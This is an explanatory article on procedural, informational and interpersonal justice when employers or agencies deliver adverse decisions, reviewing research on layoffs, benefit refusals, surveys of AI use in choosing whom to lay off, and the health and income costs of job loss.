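# Procedural justice when AI systems deliver adverse decisions to people

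## What counts as a fair procedure, and where does AI enter it?

Procedural justice is the fairness of the process that produces a decision, as distinct from the fairness of the decision itself. Psychologists and legal scholars began to study it in the 1970s by looking at how people judged legal disputes. Management researchers later applied the idea to the workplace, and the historical review *Procedural Justice* credits them with showing that it matters for almost every procedure an organization runs, from appraisals and hiring to layoffs. It matters a good deal in adverse decisions, which take something from a person or refuse it, because the person is left with a view of how the loss came about as well as the loss itself. Employers, insurers and public agencies now use AI at several points in such decisions, including statistical software that scores records and language models that write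 letters and answer questions.

Two invented cases show the stages. A logistics company decides to cut a tenth of its jobs. Its HR department collects two years of performance scores, attendance records and salaries, ranks the staff at each depot, and sends the names of the lowest-ranked to a committee of managers, who approve the list. One of them is a dispatcher who has worked there for eleven years. She hears the news on a video call with thirty other people, and a letter that afternoon gives the reason as "restructuring". She has ten days to ask for a review. She points out that nine weeks of her recorded absence were medical leave, and an HR officer rereads the file.

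In the other case, a warehouse worker with a spinal injury applies for a disability benefit. He sends a form and a letter from his doctor, and the agency adds wage records from the tax authority. A caseworker sees earnings above the limit and refuses the claim. The decision letter arrives two weeks later and gives a single reason, that he does not meet the income condition. The wages belong to another man with the same name. He appeals and encloses his payslips, and an officer who took no part in the refusal reviews the claim.

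### Four kinds of justice

The dispatcher may think it wrong that she lost her job while a less productive colleague kept his. That complaint concerns distributive justice, the fairness of the outcome itself. Colquitt's *Organizational Justice* (2012), a survey of the field, defines distributive justice as following the norm that suits the decision, whether that is reward in proportion to contribution, equal shares, or need. Employees tend to expect layoffs to depend on contribution, while disability benefits exist to meet need.

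Her other complaints concern other kinds of justice. The ranking counted medical leave against her without anyone asking her about it first, which is a matter of procedural justice. The call with thirty colleagues bears on interpersonal justice, which requires respectful and dignified treatment while the employer makes and announces the decision. The word "restructuring" bears on informational justice, which requires honest, adequate and timely reasons. It may truthfully explain why the employer had to cut posts, but it doesn't explain why it cut hers. The benefit claimant got a better explanation because his letter names the condition he failed, but it omits the wage figure and the employer's name, so he has no way to spot the mistake.

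Researchers built this list in stages. Colquitt traces the distributive part to J. Stacy Adams, who showed in 1965 that people compare their own ratio of rewards to contributions with other people's. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker added the fairness of procedures in 1975, after a series of studies of legal disputes. In 1986 Robert Bies and Joseph Moag, who were studying recruitment, noticed that the conversation in which a procedure is carried out can be fair or unfair separately from the procedure itself. Jerald Greenberg later split that idea into the interpersonal and informational kinds.

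People outside universities mostly draw these distinctions too. Colquitt describes a study in which Greenberg asked managers to recall an especially fair or unfair performance appraisal and write down what had made it so. When other managers sorted and rated the answers, procedural factors (consistent standards, a request for the employee's input, a chance to challenge the rating) grouped separately from outcomes. Robert Folger and Mary Konovsky surveyed factory employees about their latest pay rise and found that the fairness of the procedure better predicted trust in the supervisor and commitment to the company, while the fairness and size of the rise better predicted satisfaction with pay. In 2001, Colquitt compared models with one, two, three and four kinds of justice, and the four-kind model fitted people's answers best in two separate samples.

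### Leventhal's six rules

In 1980, the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed that people judge a procedure's fairness by six rules, which remain the usual checklist.

| Rule | What it asks of the decider | How the layoff or the denial could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Apply the same standard to everyone, and over time | One depot ranks staff on two years of records, another on six months |
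| Freedom from bias | Keep self-interest and prejudice out | A committee member takes a friend off the list |
| Accuracy | Rely on correct and complete information | The agency attaches a stranger's wages to the claim |
| Correctability | Leave a way to reverse a wrong decision | The HR officer who reviews the file has no power to restore a post |
| Representation of those affected | Take account of the concerns and values of the people concerned | The agency designs its form without consulting any disabled claimant |
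| Ethical standards | Avoid deceit, spying and similar conduct | The company searches private messages for staff who complain |

The rules can conflict, which matters for AI in particular. Software that applies one formula to every employee is very consistent, but if the formula treats medical leave as absence, it will make the same error about every employee who fell ill, in every depot. A group of managers would at least have erred unevenly. The list also did not settle which features people care about. Tom Tyler's *What Is Procedural Justice?* addressed that question by testing Leventhal's criteria and those of Thibaut and Walker on citizens' judgements of legal authorities.

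### Why people care how a decision came about

Thibaut and Walker argued that people prefer procedures that let them put their case because they want a good result. When somebody else has the power to decide, the next best thing is to influence what that person hears and considers. On this account, the claimant values his appeal because his payslips can overturn the refusal, and he would not value an appeal that could change nothing.

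Later experiments did not fit that last step, because people rated a procedure as fairer when they had a chance to speak even if they did not expect their words to affect the outcome. Lind and Tyler, in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988), proposed another reason. People want to belong to groups that value them, and they read their treatment by the group's authorities as evidence of their standing in the group. An authority who is neutral, listens, and behaves with respect shows people that they are full members. Dismissive treatment shows the opposite, whatever the outcome. On the standing account, the dispatcher's group call would hurt even if she agreed that the company had to cut jobs and that her name belonged on the list.

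Both accounts are meant to explain the fair process effect, the finding that people accept an outcome more readily when they think the process was fair. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) reviewed both when the literature was already enormous. The two accounts have different implications for AI. If people want control, an AI system that takes in the claimant's evidence and corrects the record should satisfy him as well as an officer would, and perhaps better if it answers the same day. If they want standing, much depends on how he interprets the use of a machine. He might equally conclude that the agency could not spare a person for him or that it treats everybody alike.

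Colquitt describes a further motive, which researchers call deontic. People object to unfair treatment because it breaks a moral rule, even when they lose nothing by it. This motive helps explain why employees who keep their jobs may still mind how the company treated those who left.

### Five places where AI can act

Neither hypothetical case involved AI, but it could have been used at five points in both, and the kind of justice at risk depends on the point.

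An AI system recommends when it ranks the depot staff or flags the benefit claim and a person then decides. In that case, accuracy and freedom from bias depend on the data, the model, and whether the committee examines the list or simply signs it. The system decides when its output takes effect before anyone checks it, as it would if the agency's software closed the claim on the night the wage record came in. The claimant would then lose the chance that a caseworker notices the odd coincidence of names.

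Writing the reasons is a separate task from making the decision. A language model can draft the dispatcher's letter regardless of who or what selected her, and can probably write a clearer and more courteous one than a hurried HR officer. But a model given only her name and the outcome has no access to the ranking, so any specific reason it gives is a guess. A fluent letter could then hide a failure of informational justice that would have been obvious if the letter had said only "restructuring". Announcing the decision through a chatbot, an automated call or a message from the HR system mainly affects interpersonal justice.

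Finally, AI can handle the appeal, either by collecting the person's account and passing it on or by ruling on the matter itself. This affects correctability, because a system that consults the same wage record will refuse again unless it can give weight to the payslips. It also affects voice, the chance to give one's side to whoever decides.

An organization can use AI at any one of these points without using it at the others. For example, an AI system may deliver a decision that a person made, or make a decision that a kind and well-briefed manager delivers. A finding about one arrangement does not carry over to another, and "AI made the decision" is too vague a description to test.

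### Layoffs that automation causes and layoffs that AI decides

News reports use "AI layoff" for two different events, which can both happen to the same person. In one, a company no longer needs dispatchers because software does their work. In the other, a company cuts jobs for any reason and uses software to choose which workers to lay off. A dispatcher replaced by software may want an honest reason, notice and severance, while one selected using software has questions about the data, the criteria and the chance to reply.

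The best-known count of the reasons employers give for job cuts comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that helps laid-off staff find new work. Employers had cited AI for 142,393 announced cuts in 2026 by the end of November, or 21 percent of the total, up from 54,694, or under 5 percent, at the same point in 2025, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) reports that total announced cuts fell by 41 percent from the same period in 2025, to 692,510.

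These figures measure what employers announce. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) notes that the tally reflects stated reasons and does not independently measure what drove each cut. The announced cuts may also not have happened yet. The exchange operator CME Group (2026) advises caution because the tally does not separate near-term cuts from later ones. Procter & Gamble's plan of November 2026, for instance, would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030.

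Employers also have reasons to misstate AI's role in layoffs, and may overstate it to investors and understate it to labour departments. NJBIA's *Survey Finds 6 in 10 Companies Make AI the Scapegoat for Layoffs* reports that 59 percent of 1,000 hiring managers surveyed by Resume.org said they stress AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than money trouble. Since 2025, New York has asked employers to disclose on their official layoff notices whether AI played a part, and Giella found that no notice did so in the following year. California will require similar notice from July 2027.

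The main figures on using AI to choose whom to lay off come from *3 in 5 Managers Use AI to Decide Who Gets Laid Off* (2026). ResumeTemplates.com, a company that offers résumé templates, commissioned the survey in July 2026 and ran it on the online polling service Pollfish. Of the 1,000 US managers surveyed, 59 percent said they use AI to help decide whom to lay off, and 43 percent said they have at least occasionally let it make a layoff decision with no human review. Among those who use it for layoffs, 80 percent have it weigh performance, 31 percent sick days or medical leave, and 14 percent age. The dispatcher's complaint therefore seems plausible. However, 91 percent of the managers said they would override a recommendation they disagreed with.

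The headline omits that ResumeTemplates.com surveyed only managers at companies with more than 500 employees who already used AI to help make decisions about their own staff. The survey therefore cannot show what share of all managers let software choose, or what share of layoffs AI decides, since a manager who let software choose once counts the same as one who does it every quarter. The answers are also self-reported, and managers may disagree about whether a quick glance at a list counts as human review.

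Resume Genius' *2026 AI Layoffs Report* (2026) covers the workers' side and is also based on a Pollfish survey from July 2026. Resume Genius, which makes résumé software, commissioned the survey of 1,000 US workers who had lost a job to downsizing, restructuring or budget cuts in the previous two years. Fifty-three percent believed that AI or automation had played a role. Twenty-two percent said their employer had told them directly that automation replaced their role, and the other 31 percent suspected it without confirmation. The survey cannot establish whether they were right. Its wording also doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of AI layoff, because a worker who thinks software took over her tasks and a worker who thinks software selected her for layoff can both answer that AI "played a role".

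The polling organization Gallup found a much lower figure. James and Pendell (2026), in *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*, report that when Gallup asked currently laid-off workers in early 2026 to give the primary reason in their own words, 1 percent named AI or automation. Most of the gap probably comes from the questions, since Gallup asked for the main cause without suggesting answers, while Resume Genius listed AI as a possible contributor and included a separate option for people who suspected it. The samples also differ, because Gallup asked only people still out of work. The two results are compatible because few laid-off workers think of AI first, even though many wonder about it when someone raises it.

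Resume Genius also found that 42 percent of the workers learned of their layoff without a one-to-one conversation, from a group meeting, an email, a workplace message or the loss of their computer access. A fair comparison for an AI system that announces layoffs has to include employers who already announce them this way.

### How to read the numbers

Research on fairness often reports its results as correlations. A correlation (*r*) runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two things move together across people. Its square is the share of variation they have in common. In studies that use Colquitt's scales, distributive and procedural justice correlate in the .50s. At .50 they share a quarter of their variation, so people who think the outcome is fair tend to think the process is fair too, with plenty of exceptions. A correlation alone cannot show which judgment came first. Because the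 four kinds of justice correlate with one another at roughly .40 to .60, their ranking can also change from one sample to the next, a problem Colquitt discusses at length.

A standardized difference, usually written *d*, is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual answers. Suppose people rate a layoff's fairness on a seven-point scale, averaging 4.5 when a manager chose whom to lay off and 3.75 when software did, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Then *d* is 0.75 / 1.5, or 0.5. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 69 percent of people in the manager group rate the layoff above the software group's average, compared with 50 percent if it made no difference who chose. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For two groups of equal size, the correlation is *r* = *d* / √(*d*² + 4), so a *d* of 0.5 corresponds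 to a correlation of about .24.

A percentage-point effect is one share minus another. Gallup found that 62 percent of laid-off workers and 50 percent of employed workers used AI once a year or less. The gap is 12 percentage points, but it can also be reported as 24 percent, because 62 is 24 percent higher than 50. Either figure compares the habits of two groups, and the gap does not mean that workers who avoid AI are 12 points more likely to lose their jobs.

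## How much does a fair procedure soften a bad outcome?

Work from the 1980s and 1990s suggested that the fair process effect is strongest among the people a decision hurts. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, reported this pattern across 45 independent samples from studies that had looked at outcome and procedure together. Some samples were students in laboratory experiments, and others were people surveyed about real decisions that affected them, such as litigants in arbitration, smokers whose employer had banned smoking at work, or staff a year into a pay freeze. Most of the samples were American, but German, Dutch and Hong Kong samples showed the same pattern.

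### Reading the interaction

Statisticians call this pattern an interaction, meaning that the effect of one thing depends on the level of another. Suppose a benefits agency grants some claims and refuses others, and handles some of each kind fairly and others unfairly. It then asks claimants to rate from 1 to 7 how willing they are to accept the decision. The average scores below are invented.

| | Fair procedure | Unfair procedure | Difference procedure makes |
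|---|---|---|---|
| Claim granted | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Claim refused | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Difference outcome makes | 2.5 | 3.5 | |

Fair handling raises refused claimants' scores by 1.5 points and successful claimants' scores by 0.5. The interaction is the difference between those two effects, 1.0 point. If there were no interaction, fair handling would raise both groups' scores by the same amount. Comparing outcomes gives the same 1.0, because refusal lowers scores by 3.5 points after an unfair procedure and by 2.5 after a fair one. So "procedure matters more when the outcome is bad" and "the outcome matters less when the procedure is fair" describe the same finding.

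Such a table is easy to overinterpret. Refused claimants who had a fair hearing still score two points below claimants who got their money after a poor process. Successful claimants also sit near the top of the scale, where a fairer process has little room to raise their scores, so part of an interaction between outcome and procedure can come from the scale's upper limit.

Brockner and Wiesenfeld did not average the results because the studies measured such different reactions, from commitment to an employer to theft. Their review therefore shows that the pattern turned up often, but not how large it is. They also counted generously, including a study in their main table if it found an interaction on at least one important measure. In one included study, a survey of 79 employees whom a supervisor had disciplined, only 5 of 18 possible interactions were significant. In a footnote, they list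 other studies that found no interaction or the reverse one.

Several of the samples concern layoffs. One was 218 laid-off people standing in an unemployment line. When they thought the severance pay was poor, advance notice had more effect on how much they wanted the government to regulate layoffs. Another was 147 factory workers who knew they were losing their jobs but had not yet left. The worse they expected the layoff to be for them, the more advance notice affected their commitment to the company.

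Procedure may matter more to people who get a bad outcome because, according to Robert Folger's referent cognitions theory, people resent a result when they can easily imagine a better one and the procedure gives them no good reason why they didn't get it. The claimant whose file contains a stranger's wages is an example. In the older self-interest account, people can put up with a bad result today if they expect better ones later, and a fair procedure is a sign that later decisions will go well. But laid-off workers can expect few later decisions from that employer, and the pattern appeared among them anyway, which suggests that hope of future benefit isn't the whole explanation.

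### Greenberg's pay cut

*Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (Greenberg, 1990) measured how much stock went missing from three factories around the time of a pay cut. This is a more objective measure than a questionnaire, which records what people are willing to admit.

The three factories belonged to one company and made small mechanical parts in the American Midwest. After losing two large contracts, the company cut pay by 15 percent for ten weeks at two of the plants instead of laying anyone off. Greenberg, whom the company had asked to help assess the effects, randomly assigned each of these plants to a different way of announcing the cut. The third plant did not depend on the lost contracts, so it kept full pay and served as the comparison.

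At plant A, the company president met with the staff for about 90 minutes and told them that the cut would prevent layoffs, that it applied to everyone including the president, and that the decision had been painful. The president used charts of the company's cash flow to show why ten weeks should be enough. The president also spent about an hour answering questions and expressed regret with each answer. At plant B, a vice president met with the staff for about 15 minutes. The vice president named the lost contracts as the reason, offered no apology, and promised to answer one or two questions before leaving to catch a plane.

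Staff from headquarters, who did not know what Greenberg expected to find, checked the inventory weekly for ten weeks before the pay cut, ten during it and ten after. They measured theft as the percentage of tools and supplies not accounted for by sales, known waste, business use or normal depreciation.

| | Plant A: full explanation | Plant B: brief explanation | Plant C: no pay cut |
|---|---|---|---|
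| Stock missing during the cut | 5.7% | 8.9% | 3.7% |
| Resignations during the cut | 1 of 63 | 12 of 52 | 0 of 65 |
| Workers' rating of pay fairness (20 to 90), before the cut | 61.2 | 56.9 | 61.3 |
| The same rating during the cut | 59.6 | 40.2 | 61.0 |

Theft at the three plants did not differ significantly before the pay cut or after full pay returned. During the cut, plant B lost 5.2 percentage points more of its stock than plant C, and plant A lost 2.0 points more. The extra theft was about three fifths lower at plant A, where workers got the fuller explanation. Those workers rated their pay about as fair as before, yet theft there still rose significantly. Perhaps some of them were angrier than they let on, or were short of money, which no explanation could change.

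The study's main weakness is that it tested each treatment in only one plant. A coin toss between two plants cannot even out their differences, so the gap could reflect local norms about stealing, or how far each workforce believed that the cut would be temporary. Greenberg raises both possibilities himself. The questionnaire figures for plant B are weaker still, because only 30 of the original 53 workers gave complete answers. The two explanations also differed in length, detail, remorse and the rank of the speaker, so nobody can tell whether the charts or the apologies were responsible for any effect.

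Management made the same decision in the same way for both plants, so by Leventhal's rules the procedure hardly differed. The plants differed in informational and interpersonal justice. A language model announcing the cut could have supplied all the facts that plant A heard. But the president may have been believable partly because of taking the same pay cut as the audience, which a model could not do.

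In a later laboratory experiment that Brockner and Wiesenfeld describe, Greenberg had 102 students do a clerical task. He varied whether he paid them in proportion to their work, how sound a basis he gave for the amount, and how considerately the experimenter treated them. Students stole the most money when they were underpaid and either given a weak basis for the amount or treated inconsiderately. Greenberg randomly assigned individuals, so differences between plants are not a concern here, but losing a few dollars in an experiment is much less serious than losing wages at work.

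*Correlates of Employee Theft*, a survey of employees at 18 fast-food restaurants, supports only part of this. Employees' views of procedural justice helped explain how much theft they had observed, but their views of their pay and how considerately managers treated them did not.

### Trust and commitment, mostly from the same survey

The best source for typical effect sizes is a meta-analysis by Colquitt, Scott and colleagues (2013), which combined results from 493 independent samples in research on fairness at work. The table gives the average correlations, before correction for imprecise measurement.

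| Reaction | Procedural | Distributive | Interpersonal | Informational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the organization | .54 | .47 | .49 | .45 |
| Trust in the supervisor | .56 | .40 | .51 | .54 |
| Commitment to the organization | .45 | .40 | .35 | .32 |
| Theft, sabotage and similar conduct | −.23 | −.22 | −.20 | −.23 |
| Performance of job tasks | .19 | .19 | .13 | .13 |

Procedural justice is linked much more strongly to how people feel about an employer than to what they do. It shares about 29 percent of its variation with trust in the organization and 20 percent with commitment, but only about 5 percent with theft and similar conduct. The links also vary widely from study to study. For procedural justice and commitment, 80 percent of the corrected correlations should lie between .32 and .74, and Colquitt and colleagues could not explain most of that spread. In one attempt, they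 compared settings in which employees stood to lose something, such as layoffs, with settings in which they stood to gain, such as pay awards, and few of the correlations differed significantly. The comparison covered only some of the relationships, but if procedure mattered far more when employees stood to lose, one would expect clearer differences.

Many of the underlying studies asked the same people about fairness and about trust in a single questionnaire. Someone who is fed up with an employer will probably rate both low, which makes the correlation overstate how much a fairer procedure would increase trust. Colquitt and colleagues acknowledge this problem but do not say what share of the studies it affects. The trust and commitment figures are best treated as upper limits on the causal effect.

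Their meta-analysis did not cover acceptance of a decision. The closest figures come from its 2001 predecessor, a meta-analysis of 183 studies that included satisfaction with the outcome. Satisfaction correlated at .52 with the fairness of the outcome and at .40 with the fairness of the procedure, the reverse of the order for trust. Folger and Konovsky found the same pattern in factory employees' reactions to their pay rises.

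Experiments on how procedures affect people's acceptance of decisions were rare for a long time. In 2009, Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues searched 500 journal articles on procedural fairness and found only 52 that reported experiments varying the procedure itself. Only three of those looked specifically at whether people accepted the decision (*Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, 2016).

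### Does fair treatment make people obey?

Public agencies also need people to cooperate after a decision. A disability agency, for example, needs claimants to report changes in their earnings honestly, including claimants it once refused. Tom Tyler has argued for decades that fair treatment secures this kind of cooperation. On his account, people who experience neutral, respectful decisions come to see the authority as legitimate, and then obey it because they think they should, even when they are unlikely to be caught. Tyler (2015) contrasts policing built on willing deference with surveillance and punishment, which are expensive and have had mixed results. The law professor Tracey Meares makes the same argument in an interview summarized by IAALS, a legal reform institute at the University of Denver. She lists voice, neutral decisions, dignified treatment and trust as the four ingredients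 of fair treatment.

Hardly anyone disputes that perceived fairness and legitimacy go together in surveys, but researchers disagree about what causes what. Someone who already distrusts the police may see any officer as unfair, or upbringing or temperament may shape both opinions. In *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, the criminologists Nagin and Telep returned in 2020 to a critique they had published three years earlier and still saw too little evidence that policies that make officers treat people more fairly also make people more law-abiding. *The Limits of Procedural Justice* similarly concludes that three decades of research had convincingly linked perceived fairness to perceived legitimacy, but had given little support to the claim that reforms in police conduct would substantially raise cooperation.

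*Reassessing the Relationship Between Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy* examined which came first among young offenders, their opinion of police fairness or their opinion of police legitimacy, and allowed for the possible influence of characteristics that do not change over time. It remained unclear whether fair policing builds legitimacy in that group.

Some experimental evidence supports Tyler. In a London School of Economics thesis, Posch used a randomized trial of policing in Scotland and experiments on online samples from the United States and Britain, and found that procedural justice influences how legitimate people think the police are. Posch also found that it works through a personal sense of power, not social identity. This fits the idea that people want control better than the idea that they want standing in a group.

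The evidence that fair treatment leads people to see an authority as legitimate is therefore stronger than the evidence that this belief leads them to obey. Most of the evidence for both comes from encounters with the police. A police stop is brief and often does the person little harm, whereas a refused benefit can leave a household without income for months, so the size of any effect may not carry over to such decisions.

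### When people want a particular result

Esaiasson and colleagues compared the effects of procedure and outcome in experiments in Sweden. In 18 vignette experiments, participants read about a public decision, such as whether schools should ban religious symbols, and said which result they wanted. They then learned who had made the decision (for example, citizens in a referendum or expert administrators) and what the result was. In nine field experiments, the researchers gave high-school classes money, about 290 dollars on average, to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party. Some classes voted and others had the choice made for them. In one version, the researchers interfered with a vote by making the class vote again. Participants rated the fairness of the process and their willingness to accept the decision, each on a seven-point scale.

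An experiment with adult travellers at Gothenburg's central station shows how procedure and outcome combine to affect acceptance. The researchers rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1 and separated the paths by which each factor could affect acceptance.

Letting citizens decide instead of experts raised perceived fairness by 0.285, and moving from the bottom to the top of the fairness scale was associated with a 0.378 rise in acceptance. Multiplying these gives an indirect effect on acceptance, through perceived fairness, of about 0.108. Adding the procedure's direct effect of −0.011, which is indistinguishable from zero, gives a total effect of 0.097.

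Getting the preferred result directly raised acceptance by 0.323. It also raised perceived fairness by 0.196, which raised acceptance by about another 0.074 (0.196 × 0.378). The outcome's total effect on acceptance was 0.397, four times the procedure's. Across the main experiments, Esaiasson and colleagues estimated that the outcome effect was about twice the procedure effect.

The outcome had a smaller effect on how fair people thought the procedure was. People who lost rated the same procedure as less fair than people who won did. If that also happens after layoffs, some of the correlation between perceived fairness and acceptance in the survey research reflects disappointment at the result.

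The experiments also did not show the interaction that Brockner and Wiesenfeld had reported, in which procedure matters more to people who lose. Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers measured. In many of the earlier field studies, researchers asked people how fair they thought a procedure was, while the Swedish team changed the procedure itself and treated the opinion as a result. Losing may affect a person's opinion of a procedure even when the procedure itself is unrelated to the loss.

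The Swedish results do not apply directly to a layoff, either. The participants were mostly high-school students, and the decisions applied to a whole town or class. Someone who loses a dispute over religious symbols can complain that the public got it wrong, but the dispatcher's complaint is that the company misread her own record. Esaiasson and colleagues warn against generalizing between policy decisions and decisions about individuals. But they add that many laboratory experiments on decisions about individuals also found much larger effects from the outcome than from the procedure. The researchers tended to treat those outcome effects only as a check that the experiment had worked.

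Efforts to show people who lost that someone listened to them run into the same difficulty. In another study, Esaiasson and co-workers found that listening to citizens and explaining a policy won more approval than following majority opinion, provided citizens believed that politicians had paid attention, but people on the losing side were reluctant to believe this. Whether they would believe it of a chatbot is a separate question for experiments on voice.

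### What the loser is left with

The evidence suggests that a fair procedure makes people modestly more willing to accept a bad decision. In the Gothenburg experiment, letting citizens vote raised acceptance by about a tenth of the scale, but employers don't let staff vote on their own layoffs. Fair treatment probably has a larger effect on trust and commitment, though a smaller one than correlations of .45 to .55 suggest. Greenberg found effects on theft and resignations that were much larger than the averages for conduct at work, but he studied one company with one plant per condition, which is weak evidence that other employers would see effects as large.

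A fair procedure can make a bad outcome more damaging to self-esteem. Brockner and Wiesenfeld noticed that the usual softening effect tended to reverse when researchers asked people how they felt about themselves. One of their examples is a study of 69 students who had just received exam results. Brockner, Heuer and colleagues later confirmed that outcomes affect self-esteem more when the procedure is fair, and traced this to how people explain their results. Someone who fails under a biased procedure can blame the procedure, but under a fair one the most likely explanation is their own performance. The effect should be strongest when an employer uses performance scores to choose whom to lay off. A careful, accurate ranking is the better procedure by every one of Leventhal's rules, but a dispatcher laid off because of it also learns that she was among the worst at her job.

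The measures favour the employer because they track trust, commitment, stock losses and resignations, which all matter to the organization. Greenberg recommended explaining pay cuts partly because it was a "very effective (and totally free)" way to reduce theft. It was free for the company, but the staff at plant A still lost 15 percent of their pay for ten weeks. Their full pay was then restored, whereas a laid-off worker's wages do not return, however well the company explains the layoff.

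## What does the way a job is ended do to people?

Losing a job harms people however the employer handles it. A better procedure can reduce only the harm caused by the handling, so the size of the total harm matters.

### What the loss itself costs

Finland's recession of the early 1990s provides unusually good evidence on how job loss affects health, because unemployment reached almost 25 percent and plant closures put healthy workers out of work along with sick ones. In *Causally-informative analyses of the effect of job displacement*, Zellers, Azzi and colleagues (2025) followed 590,823 private-sector employees through national registers until 2020. All of them had held steady jobs before the recession, and 114,257 lost theirs because their workplace closed or cut at least half its staff.

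Zellers and colleagues estimated that, after allowing for differences such as age and education, people who lost their jobs had a death rate 17 percent higher than those who did not in the years to 2000, and 9 percent higher over the whole period to 2020 (hazard ratios of 1.17 and 1.09). About 16 of every 100 workers in the study died over those three decades, so the 9 percent difference amounts to a little more than one extra death per 100 people. Deaths from suicide, alcohol, accidents and violence were higher from the first decade, while excess deaths from cancer and heart disease appeared only in the longer follow-ups.

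The main doubt is whether the people who lost their jobs were already in worse health. An employer that cuts half its staff still chooses which half, and if it tends to choose people who are ill, their illness accounts for some of the later deaths. When Zellers and colleagues matched workers who lost their jobs with similar workers who kept them, the effect shrank somewhat but did not disappear. The extra risk was highest for people who lost their jobs in 1990 or 1991, and people who lost them in 1994 had none.

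The harm can extend to the family. Gathmann, Huttunen and colleagues (2025), in *In Sickness and in Health*, estimated 1,100 additional deaths for every 100,000 men who lost their jobs, 40 percent of them among the men's spouses. They found no comparable harm after women lost jobs.

American figures are less precise. In *Layoff experience in adulthood and all-cause mortality among US adults, 1979-2022*, Yu, Kezios and colleagues (2025) counted the layoffs that 7,234 people had up to 2012 and the deaths among them over the next ten years. People with one layoff had a death rate 23 percent higher than people with none, but the confidence interval ran from no difference to 51 percent higher. The estimate for two or more layoffs was higher and even less certain.

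Picchio and Ubaldi (2024), in *Unemployment and Health*, combined the results of many studies and concluded that unemployment damages health on average, though the effect is quite small. The harm was greatest for mental health and worse after long spells out of work. Studies that accounted more carefully for bad health leading to unemployment found smaller effects.

Even for depression, the findings conflict. The review *Preventing depression in high-income countries* lists two analyses of the same national survey of older Americans. Gallo and co-workers found more depressive symptoms among people who had lost a job involuntarily, while Salm found no increase among people whose employer had closed. A closure may hurt less because it isn't a judgement on any particular worker. But it is at least as likely that employers lay off people who are already struggling, which would make ordinary layoffs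 seem to cause more depression than they do.

The income losses are large and depend heavily on where the worker lives. In *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries*, Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues (2023) applied the same method to records from seven European countries so that the results would be comparable. They studied workers who lost a job in a mass layoff after at least three years in it. Five years later, earnings were about 10 percent below their old level in Denmark and Sweden and about 30 percent below it in Italy, Spain and Portugal. Most of the gap arose because southern Europeans were less likely to find work again. Among those who did, daily wages were 4 percent lower in Denmark and 17 percent lower in Spain.

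The effects of mass layoffs may differ from those of smaller ones. Swedish employers often have to lay off their newest staff first, which lets researchers compare workers just on either side of the seniority cutoff. Using this rule, Cederlöf (2025) found in *Reconsidering the Cost of Job Loss* that earnings losses were permanent only after mass layoffs, while earnings recovered fully after smaller ones.

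These registers record dates, wages and causes of death, but not whether workers got an apology or an explanation, or found out they had lost their job when their password stopped working. Researchers who want to know how a job loss was handled have had to ask the people involved, and almost all have asked about attitudes.

### Explanations, loyalty and lawsuits

Wanberg, Bunce and Gavin (1999), in *Perceived fairness of layoffs among individuals who have been laid off*, surveyed laid-off people more than once to see whether their opinions changed after they found a new job. They measured three features of the layoff: whether the employer explained how and why it carried out the layoff, whether people could get a wrong decision corrected, and the severance benefits. They also measured people's earlier commitment to the company and their general tendency to negative feelings, since people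 with that tendency would probably view a layoff more negatively too.

The explanation stood out. People who had received one thought the layoff fairer, were more willing to speak well of the employer, and had less desire to sue. These links held even among people who had found new work, so they don't just reflect the bitterness of people still short of money. But the researchers did not decide who got an explanation. Employers that explain themselves may also be better in other ways, and people who already resent the company may not count what it told them as an explanation.

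*The Winding Road from Employee to Complainant* (Lind, Greenberg, Scott and Welchans, 2000) is the best-known study of actual legal claims, rather than just the desire to sue. It was based on interviews with 996 people who had recently been laid off or dismissed. The two factors most strongly associated with a claim of wrongful termination were how people felt the employer had treated them at the time and how much they expected to win. Joel Brockner later reported in the *Harvard Business Review* that 1 percent of those who thought the process had been very fair filed a claim, compared with 17 percent of those who thought it very unfair.

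The difference is large, at 16 percentage points or seventeen times the rate, but most people who felt badly treated still did not sue. Not all of the difference comes from the treatment. Someone preparing a case has reason to dwell on every slight. An employer that humiliates people on their last day may also be more likely to have broken the law when choosing whom to dismiss, so its former staff may sue more often because they have better cases. The role of expected winnings also fits the older self-interest account of fairness.

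Employers tend to read the finding as a way to save legal costs, but its value to workers is more ambiguous. The dispatcher whose medical leave counted against her may well have a legal claim, and a kind manager and a well-written letter could leave her worse off by persuading her not to pursue it.

US law requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, so some people have to keep working after they learn they will lose their jobs. Researchers asked 147 skilled workers in this position about their conduct, including whether they still helped out beyond what the job required. Their conduct depended most on how fair they thought the layoff process was, and that judgment depended most on whether they got an adequate explanation and respectful treatment.

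*Laid Off, but Still Loyal* (Naumann, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) studied commitment to the company among 147 laid-off workers at a large manufacturing plant, who are probably the same group. Workers who were treated more considerately tended to be more committed, and their sense that the company supported its staff explained this link in the statistical model. On this account, workers take the way a manager speaks to them as evidence of whether the organization cares what happens to them. This is close to Lind and Tyler's idea that people judge their standing in a group by how its authorities treat them. The effect of a considerate message from software is therefore hard to predict, because workers might or might not take it as evidence that the organization cares.

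### The people who stay

Most employees usually keep their jobs in a layoff, and the company needs these "survivors", as researchers call them, to work well afterwards. They have watched how the employer treated the colleagues who lost their jobs, and they may reasonably expect the same treatment if they are laid off later.

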